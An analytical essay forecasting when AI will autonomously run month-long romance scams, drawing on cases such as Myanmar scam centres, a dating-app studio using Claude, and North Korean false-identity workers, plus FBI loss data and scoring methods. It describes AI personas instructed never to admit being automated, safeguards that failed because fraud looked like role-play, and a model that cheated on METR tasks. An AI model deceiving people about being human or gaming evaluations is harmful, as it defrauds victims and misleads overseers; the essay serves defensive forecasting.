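Both dates tend to be late. Researchers often test an ability well after models acquire it, and investigators discover a crime after it has begun, so

observed lead = true lead + delay in discovering the crime − delay in testing the ability

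Squire's free-furniture scam is an example of late testing. The buyer usually paid by the third turn, and models could hold a three-turn conversation years before Squire tested them in 2026.

A case counts as autonomous here only if AI carried the long stretch of conversation.

### The scam centre in Myanmar

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker in the Associated Press investigation of June 2026, can't have spent four days on most of the 50,000 people he targeted in a month. If he held about 100 conversations at a time, as in a typical shift, and kept each going for the four days his instructions allowed, he would have completed about 750 in the month, or 1.5% of the people he targeted. His targets lived in at least 17 countries, according to Kinetz.

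He used software built on American AI models. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that worked with the Associated Press, examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One translated between more than 100 languages and included a GPT-4 role-play chatbot that could help a worker pose as an expert. The other managed chats on 15 platforms, generated automated replies and helped scammers pass victims to one another.

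The automated replies come closest to autonomous misuse, but people still ran the operation, and AI only assisted them over the four days. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency payments, placed full automation in the future, describing a world in which "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore" (quoted in *US tech powers global scam industry*, Altoona Mirror, 2026, a reprint of the investigation).

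### The dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese studio behind a network of dating apps that used Anthropic's model Claude to carry on conversations as the apps' personas. Anthropic's counts of 4,700 personas and 25,000 people cover just two weeks in April 2026. The studio told the personas never to admit that they were automated and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

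Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or at most 94 per person on average. If that figure covers only Claude's side and people replied to every message, the average is about 190 in both directions. The hypothetical con, at 30 messages a day, would reach 420 in the same time. Many users probably talked to several personas, which would make the average conversation shorter. Some conversations may have been far longer, but two weeks of data can't show how long they lasted in total.

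The studio also needed less coherence than a romance-baiting gang does. Messages used up a quota that users refilled with in-app coins they bought, so a chat could make money before it broke down. This resembles an older business run by people. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) describes dating platforms whose marketing partners employ "chat operators" to build models' profiles and translate their love notes. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates.

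The studio hired people mainly to prove that someone was real, which suggests that this was the obstacle it found hardest. A perfectly consistent text persona still can't provide that proof. The workers made video calls, followed users on social media, and chose their text replies from three suggestions by a weaker model. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Anthropic doesn't report how many did, or after how many messages, although those figures would be the closest thing yet to a survival curve from a real fraud.

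Claude's safeguards posed little obstacle. Claude stayed in persona in virtually all the exchanges Anthropic sampled because each one looked like ordinary role-play.

Muncaster reports a similar claim about phone farms. Human Security estimated that $2,790 a month could pay for a scam operation with an AI layer, and said a bot can sustain hundreds of conversations at once. This describes what a product can do, but putting a date on autonomous use would require a dated fraud in which a bot did this.

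### Jobs under false identities

North Korean IT workers use AI to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* describes how Claude invented personas and professional histories for them. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* adds that the workers used Claude to prepare for interviews, write code and communicate with their teams every day.

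AI may therefore have written much of what the employer saw. But the scheme began before language models were widely used, and a person still held each job. The median of 122 days before detection in Mandiant's cases measures how long a person lasted, often with AI's help. In jobs with few meetings, automating the rest of the work might be only a small step, since the model already writes the code and the messages. AI has not held such a job alone in any documented case.

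### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after five months of preparation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the sequence of events from Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a compromised copy. Binance spotted the infection and gave him a new computer, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were.

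In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, received a message from someone posing as a project director at a fake company. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

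People appear to have run this con. The known use of AI came near the end and did not involve a persona. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

Five months also overstates how long the attackers had to stay coherent. The June infection required no conversation, and the deception of the second engineer lasted at most seven weeks, from the start of September to 20 October. People can reuse a persona for much longer. The Record reports that investigators linked a theft from the crypto platform Drift to another in October 2024 partly because the personas overlapped.

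### The dates side by side

The table combines these cases with the required lengths estimated earlier. "Est." marks a rough estimate, and a dash marks a date not yet established. For any row, there may be an earlier test or case than the one listed.

| Category | Required length | First public test at that length | Assisted use by | Autonomous use by | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phishing | One message | April 2023 at the latest | — | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | 32 to 40 months, probably far too long |
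| Short phone scam | Minutes to days | — | — | — | — |
| Business email compromise | 2 to 20 messages (est.) | — | 2025 | — | — |
| Romantic chat for a week | 7 days | December 2025 | Late 2024 | April 2026, length of chats unknown | 4 months, if the chats were long enough |
| Romance-baiting, the whole Line | Weeks to months | None known | Late 2024 | None known | — |
| Job under a false identity | 1 to 4 months | — | August 2025 | None known | — |
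| Fake recruitment (Binance) | Up to 7 weeks with one person | — | — | None known | — |
| Trust-building in open-source software | 29 months | — | — | None known | — |

Only two rows have both dates, and neither gives a reliable lead time. Researchers were testing AI-written phishing emails by April 2023. For the autonomous case, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI workflows registered domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins while a person mainly adjusted the workflows. But criminals were sending phishing emails in bulk with ordinary software long before language models existed. Someone almost certainly connected a model to such software before December 2025 without a threat report describing it.

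The four-month lead in romantic chat depends heavily on which test the forecaster chooses. It is counted from December 2025, when Gressel and colleagues published their seven-day experiment. One of the models they used, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came out in February 2025, so the ability existed at least ten months before the public learned of it, and counting from that release gives a lead of 14 months. If the forecaster instead used METR's time horizons and required the 12.5 hours of the longest stretch in the hypothetical con, the lead would be two months. If they required the full 45 hours, it would be minus seven months, because the horizon reached that length only after the apps were running.

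One usable pair of dates is not enough to calculate how much the lead varies or to tell whether coherence length predicts misuse better than the date alone. The table fits the prediction that criminals automate short frauds before long ones, since it contains no documented autonomous case of a con that takes months. This is weak support, because long cons also take longer to discover. If a gang had automated phishing and a three-month con on the same day in September 2026, victims could have reported the phishing within hours, but the con would still be going on in early December.

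The empty cells also don't show that criminals have tried to run long cons with AI and failed. Gressel and colleagues suggest that syndicates may prefer to keep a profitable human operation, or may be unable to reorganise it quickly.

### Assisted misuse came first

The dates support the view that AI-assisted harm begins well before AI can sustain a long scam. Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam-compound insiders from late 2024 on and found that they were already using ChatGPT every day. The first week-long test was published about a year later, so a forecaster who waited for it would have missed the first harm.

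In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported a Telegram romance-scam bot that generated dating-app messages for other scammers. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026, OpenAI described accounts that used ChatGPT alongside other tools while posing as a dating agency and as law firms.

The role-play chatbot that C4ADS examined shows how little coherence this kind of help requires from a model when the worker keeps track of the conversation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, whose time horizon on METR's tasks was a few minutes, yet software makers found it worth selling to people who needed to impersonate an expert.

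False-identity jobs follow the same pattern. AI was helping people keep these jobs by mid-2025, but no AI has yet been shown to stay coherent long enough to hold one alone for four months. So for both romance scams and false-identity jobs, the indicator lags behind the first harm. At best it could lead full automation, but the only evidence for this is a single, uncertain lead of four months.

Assisted misuse might give more warning than a coherence test. In romantic chat, it appeared roughly a year and a half before autonomous misuse on dating apps. However, in false-identity jobs, it has gone on for well over a year without a known autonomous case. Forecasters can't yet tell whether this is a false alarm or an early warning.

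### Why loss totals can't isolate AI

Official statistics have the advantage for this comparison of covering every kind of fraud. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center passed $20 billion in 2025, with investment fraud the largest part, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). In the table below, the category totals come from the FBI, and the overall total and AI-related amounts come from PPC Land's account of the same data.

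| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The AI-related figures come from 22,364 complaints that referred to AI. A victim has to notice AI to mention it, and the FBI says many do not. The label also covers both a fake celebrity video and an AI that ran the whole con. The fraud categories don't match the stages of a con either. A romance-baiting victim loses money through a fake investment, so the case could appear under romance or investment fraud.

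There is also no trend to study, because the FBI first tracked AI in complaints in 2025, as Techlicious notes. Romance losses rose by 38% that year, according to KSL, which means an increase of about $256 million. If there were no AI-related romance losses in 2024, the $19 million reported in 2025 would account for 7% of the increase. The true figure would have to be more than 13 times the reported one to account for all of it. That is possible, given how routinely scam workers use ChatGPT, but many of those scams would have succeeded without it.

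Changes in reporting complicate the totals further. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17% from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Part of the 26% rise in losses may therefore reflect more people complaining. One large theft can also obscure a trend. The Binance hackers ran a long con whose length was not due to AI, and they took almost seven times what Americans told the FBI they lost to romance scams in all of 2025.

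### Hidden crimes and late dates

Much fraud is never reported to the police, and American agencies differ on the losses that are reported. Federal Trade Commission data cited by ICIJ show $1.47 billion in romance scam losses for 2025, 58% more than the FBI's figure. The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans that year at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

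Both estimates are about 7.1 times the amounts reported to the FBI, so the federation seems to have scaled up AI-related losses by the same factor as everything else. If so, it adjusted its AI figure for victims who don't complain, but not separately for those who complain without realising that AI was involved.

Threat reports avoid that problem, because a developer can see what its model wrote. But each developer sees only how its own models were used. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and images. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude built into scam software. After the Associated Press shared its findings, OpenAI banned three accounts that had supported scams, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed them. If a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there may be no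 developer who can see what the model writes.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A fully automated scam is more likely to meet that description than one in which a worker uses AI to polish messages, so counting published cases would exaggerate how common autonomous misuse is.

The date recorded for a case can be months later than the misuse itself. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, dates the Myanmar case to 29 June 2026, within a day of the Associated Press story. But a photograph with that story shows Koorimannil back in India on 12 March, and C4ADS had published its analysis of the scam tools in February. A forecaster who took the database's date as the date of use would place it at least three and a half months too late.

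The dating apps have the same problem. Anthropic observed them in April and published in September, so using the publication date would lengthen the lead from four months to nine. The studio also needed time to build more than 20 apps, and its personas could have been in use before December 2025. In that case, AI was running romantic chats before the first public week-long test, and the table lists the two events in the wrong order.

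## Making, scoring and revising the forecast

Forecasters have only one doubtful lead time, so they can't yet say whether coherence length predicts misuse, but they can make a forecast that could be proved wrong. The example here is whether, by a given date, credible reporting will document a criminal operation in which AI runs the Line, the trust-building stage of a romance-baiting scam, for 30 days with no person on the scammers' side of the conversations.

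### Resolution criteria

Two people could read the same threat report and answer that question differently, for example if a worker made one video call on day 12. These criteria should settle most such disputes:

1. The operation aims to take money from people by deceiving them about whom they are talking to. Research trials and simulations don't count.
2. For at least ten targets, the first and last messages of the trust-building stage are at least 30 days apart, and both sides wrote on at least 20 of those days.
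3. During that time, AI composed and sent every message to those targets. No person wrote, chose, edited or approved a message, or spoke to the target by phone or video. People may set up the software and pick the targets.
4. A court, police force, AI developer, security company or established news organisation publishes these facts by the deadline, based on chat logs, court evidence or the operation's own records.
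5. If the published reports leave any of these facts out, the answer is no.

The fifth criterion will probably decide most cases. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, from August 2026, describes criminals in Poipet, Cambodia, who used ChatGPT "to run romance fraud", but does not specify who sent the messages or for how long. Judges should also check whether a news story describes a new case. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) covered the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues eight months after the experiment was published.

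| Case | Fraud? | No person in the conversations? | 30 days? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps (Anthropic) | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Apparently, for some personas | Unknown, two weeks of data | No |
| Myanmar scam centre (Kinetz) | Yes | No | No, four days | No |
| Poipet (TechRadar) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Seven-day experiment (Gaetano) | No, research | Yes | No | No |

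The dating apps come closest. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's findings, AI fully controlled some of the profiles, and Claude made an excuse when a user asked for a photo or a video call. A user could easily have talked to such a persona for 30 days, but Anthropic published only two weeks of data. If someone released older logs, the answer could change to yes without any improvement in the models. The forecaster should therefore record both when the conversations took place and when the report came out.

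### From 347 messages to 1,200

The inputs here are illustrative. At 40 messages a day, 30 days of conversation takes 1,200 messages. Suppose the best closed model has an L50 of 347 messages, as in the first example of the repair model. The number of doublings left is

log₂(1,200 / 347) = 1.8

L50 reaches 1,200 messages in about 7 months (July 2027) if coherence length doubles every 4 months, and in about 14 months (February 2028) if it doubles every 8 months.

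Criminals might then wait another three months for an open-weight model to catch up, and the conversations take a month. Publication adds about five months, judging by Anthropic's report on the dating apps. Adding these nine months moves the two dates to April and November 2028.

Nobody has established a doubling time for coherence length. Both figures here are doubling times for task horizons, and even those are disputed. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, presents three possible trends, which are doubling every 7 months, doubling every 3.5 months, and a fast period followed by a return to 7 months by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is close to the fastest of these.

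Coherence may not grow exponentially. The record score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen in a nearly straight line, so it has no constant doubling time, and in one test a newer Claude model showed more persona drift than an older one.

### How many conversations have to last

A fraudster with thousands of targets may need only one conversation in ten to last. If the hazard is constant, L10 is already about 1,150 messages, and hardly any gap remains.

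| Share of conversations that must reach 1,200 messages | Length the model manages now | Doublings left | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (L90) | 53 | 4.5 | 18 months | 36 months |
| 50% (L50) | 347 | 1.8 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10% (L10) | 1,150 | 0.06 | 1 week | 2 weeks |

The forecaster's choice of reliability affects the date more than the doubling time does. Using L10 instead of L50 brings the date forward by 7 or 14 months, depending on the doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 8 delays the L50 date by 7 months and the L10 date by only a week.

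The resolution criteria effectively set a low reliability threshold, because they require only ten long conversations. With a hazard of 0.002 per message, about 9% of conversations would reach 1,200 messages if the targets kept replying, so a gang that started 1,000 would have about 90 that lasted. On these inputs, coherence is no longer the obstacle, and most of the remaining wait comes from access, set-up and reporting.

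That conclusion depends on the hazard being constant. In the earlier example with a rising hazard, L50 was also 347 messages, but L10 was only 630. The gap between them is 0.9 doublings, or a wait of roughly four to seven months.

### Probabilities by date

Since the figure of 347 messages is based on made-up slip rates, forecasting a single date would suggest far more knowledge than anyone has. The next table gives several values for each input, with probabilities that are judgments, not measurements.

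| Input | Values | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings left | 0, 1.8 or 4.5 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Doubling time | 4 or 8 months | 50% each |
| Wait for a model that cooperates | 0 or 4 months | 50% each |
| Set-up and the conversations | 1 or 12 months | 50% each |
| Reporting delay | 5 or 10 months | 50% each |

The wait for a cooperative model can be zero, because the dating-app studio got a closed model to play its personas. If the inputs are independent, adding the months for every combination gives a 19% chance of a qualifying report by the end of 2027, 58% by the end of 2028 and 84% by the end of 2029.

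These figures assume that no other obstacle stops the fraud and that somebody eventually publishes enough detail. If there is a 60% chance that both assumptions hold, the probabilities fall to 11%, 35% and 51%.

The forecast depends far more on the number of doublings left than on the doubling time. The probability for the end of 2028 would be 53% if the forecaster were certain that no doublings remained, and 4% if they were certain that 4.5 remained. It would be 39% if they were certain that the doubling time was 4 months, and 31% if they were certain that it was 8 months.

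### Three rival forecasts

A forecaster could answer the same question using METR's time horizon. At a minute per message, 1,200 messages are 20 hours of human work. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the horizon is about a work week, which is already longer than that. On the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate, the horizon is 2.7 hours, which is 2.9 doublings too short. Closing that gap would take about ten months at METR's latest rate. Weighting the two horizons equally and keeping the other inputs unchanged gives forecasts of 11%, 38% and 60% for the three dates.

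The published time horizons can be hard to interpret. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR couldn't get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. The model would miss the 20-hour requirement only under the first scoring method.

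A cost-based forecast starts from the low price of AI-run romance scams in *Cheap Date?*. Francis, Bright and Gallacher expect such scams to increase. If price is the deciding factor, criminals have been able to afford these scams for some time, and the only remaining delays are in setting them up and reporting them. With the same 60% allowance for everything else, the probabilities are 30%, 60% and 60%.

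The simplest rival method counts news reports and ignores the models. At least six public reports since February 2025 describe criminals using AI in romance scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) refers back to the first, which covered a network that approached American men in their 40s by replying to their posts about golf. The others cover the Telegram bot that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the fake dating service in Claims Journal, the Myanmar scam centre, the Poipet campaign and the dating apps. None of the six cases meets the criteria.

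Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, gives the chance of at least one success in the next k cases after n failures:

k / (n + 1 + k)

At the current rate, about 3.5 more reports would appear by the end of 2027, 7 by the end of 2028 and 10 by the end of 2029. With n = 6, the chances by those dates are 33%, 49% and 59%. These are probably too high for such strict criteria, because the rule starts with every possible success rate being equally likely.

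| Forecast | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence length | 11% | 35% | 51% |
| Time horizon | 11% | 38% | 60% |
| Cost | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Past reports | 33% | 49% | 59% |
| Average of the four | 21% | 45% | 57% |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) similarly combines separate forecasts of AI progress, taking a weighted average of those based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programming), revenue and time horizon. It gives uplift the most weight, partly because the level of uplift that would correspond to the milestone is clearer. For fraud, no record of past forecasts exists to justify unequal weights, so the forecast here uses a simple average.

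### Brier scores

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a qualifying report appears by the end of 2028, the coherence forecast scores 0.42 and the cost forecast 0.16. If none appears, they score 0.12 and 0.36.

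Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If they believe the true probability is q but announce p, the score they should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Nguyen and Fithian used several such rules to test their time-horizon curves.

One question can't show whether coherence length is useful. The coherence and time-horizon forecasts for 2028 are three percentage points apart, so they will get almost the same score whatever happens.

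In a fair test, forecasters would give one set of probabilities using cost, time horizons and past reports, and a second set that also uses measured coherence lengths. Coherence length adds information if the second set's average score on new questions is lower by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose the forecasts in the first set are all 50%, while those in the second are 70% for half the questions and 30% for the rest, and the events happen at those rates. The average scores would be 0.25 and 0.21. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions. There are only a handful of fraud categories, and questions about the same gangs and models aren't independent.

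Asking about several durations would help forecasters tell whether coherence or cost is the obstacle. If it is coherence, AI-run cons lasting 7 days should appear about 8 to 17 months before those lasting 30 days, because the two lengths are 2.1 doublings apart. If it is cost, the longer cons shouldn't take much longer to appear, because a month of messages is still cheap. Longer cons also take longer to discover, so forecasters should compare the dates of the conversations, not of the reports.

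### How Cotra's forecast aged

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she explains that the best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up.

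Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, with ten months still to go. The model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

By November the horizon was about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. The January median was too low, and so far the correction looks too high, although METR has changed its tasks since then. She had given a 20% chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours, and a judge would need a more exact figure than "about a work week" to score that part of the forecast.

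Other forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded them again even after he had raised them. Two surprises in the same direction suggest that the assumed trend was too slow.

A coherence forecast could go wrong just as quickly. The rise from 5 hours to 12 was 1.3 doublings in two and a half months. A similar jump in L50 would leave only 0.5 of the 1.8 doublings in the worked example, and the remaining wait would be two to four months.

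Cotra also explains why AI might become able to do the longest tasks at almost the same time. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to split. If long projects can be split well enough, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on work of any length. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from a general sense of it that written records don't capture.

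If cons can be split into parts as well as software projects can, an AI that could manage a 30-day con with good notes might soon manage a 90-day one. This would weaken the test based on several durations, because longer cons could appear soon after shorter ones even if coherence had been the obstacle.

### Asking experts what a score means

The 60% allowance in the worked forecast is a guess, and a panel of experts might improve on it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for malware in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model if that task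 were the hardest one the model could solve.

The experts started from a 25% chance without AI, gave an estimate, then discussed and revised it. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked.

The experts had worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. For the fourth task, the final estimates in one group were between 55% and 60%, while both estimates in the other were 33%. The first group thought a model that could solve such a hard task would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought real malware was much messier than a self-contained puzzle. Measuring the model's score more precisely would not have settled this disagreement. Some participants also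 felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

A larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), builds models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts made estimates for one of these models, and language models playing experts made estimates for all nine. The language models' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but often lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each of five levels of capability.

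In the follow-up, Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people, so they used hacking benchmarks for those steps too. This gap matters for fraud. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

In a fraud version, investigators and former scam-compound workers could estimate the chance that a syndicate would take a target through the whole Line using a model with an L50 of 50, 350, 1,200 or 5,000 messages. They would see the four lengths in random order. They might well split as the malware experts did, this time over whether results from paid participants apply to a person in love.

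### When to revise

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a useful model for revising forecasts. The group tentatively plans a new forecast every quarter and lists its reasons for each change. In three months, one member's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to a new version of METR's tasks. Forecasters should record changes in measurement like this separately from changes in what AI can do, and keep the old forecast so they can still score it.

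Some observations should trigger a revision at once:

| Observation | What to change |
|---|---|
| A lab measures messages until the first unrepaired slip for several generations of models | Replace the borrowed doubling times |
| A model with notes keeps a backstory consistent with a human tester for 1,200 messages | Put more weight on zero doublings left |
| A threat report gives the length of AI-run conversations, or the point at which users became suspicious | Check the resolution criteria again and estimate the hazard from real fraud |
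| Developers get better at detecting fraud that looks like role-play | Lengthen the wait for a cooperative model |
| Rescued workers say syndicates have cut their chat staff | Shorten the set-up time, even if no report meets the criteria |
| Logs show why AI-run cons failed | Give coherence more weight if victims noticed contradictions, and less if banks stopped the payments |

### What a few months' warning is worth

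A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the threat, multiplied by the losses the precaution would prevent, is greater than the precaution's cost. Suppose a bank could spend $2 million on new checks that would save $8 million if AI-run long cons arrived. The checks are worth adding if the probability of that is above 25%. All four forecasts for the end of 2028 are above 25%, so the bank doesn't need to know which is best. For the end of 2027, the bank would wait if it used the coherence or time-horizon forecast, but would add the checks if it used either of the other two.

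The bank should also count back from the date of the report to the date of the fraud. With a reporting delay of 5 to 10 months, a fraud that becomes public at the end of 2028 would have happened between about February and July of that year.

Within a few months, a bank could start delaying large payments to new recipients and train staff to ask customers whether they have ever met the recipient. A dating platform could add live video checks and test tools that monitor whole conversations. It could also agree in advance how to share evidence with other companies, as Anthropic did when it passed details of the apps to Apple, Google and other AI labs.

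A regulator probably couldn't pass a law in that time, but it could ask AI developers to include conversation lengths in their threat reports, which would show how long AI personas last in real frauds.
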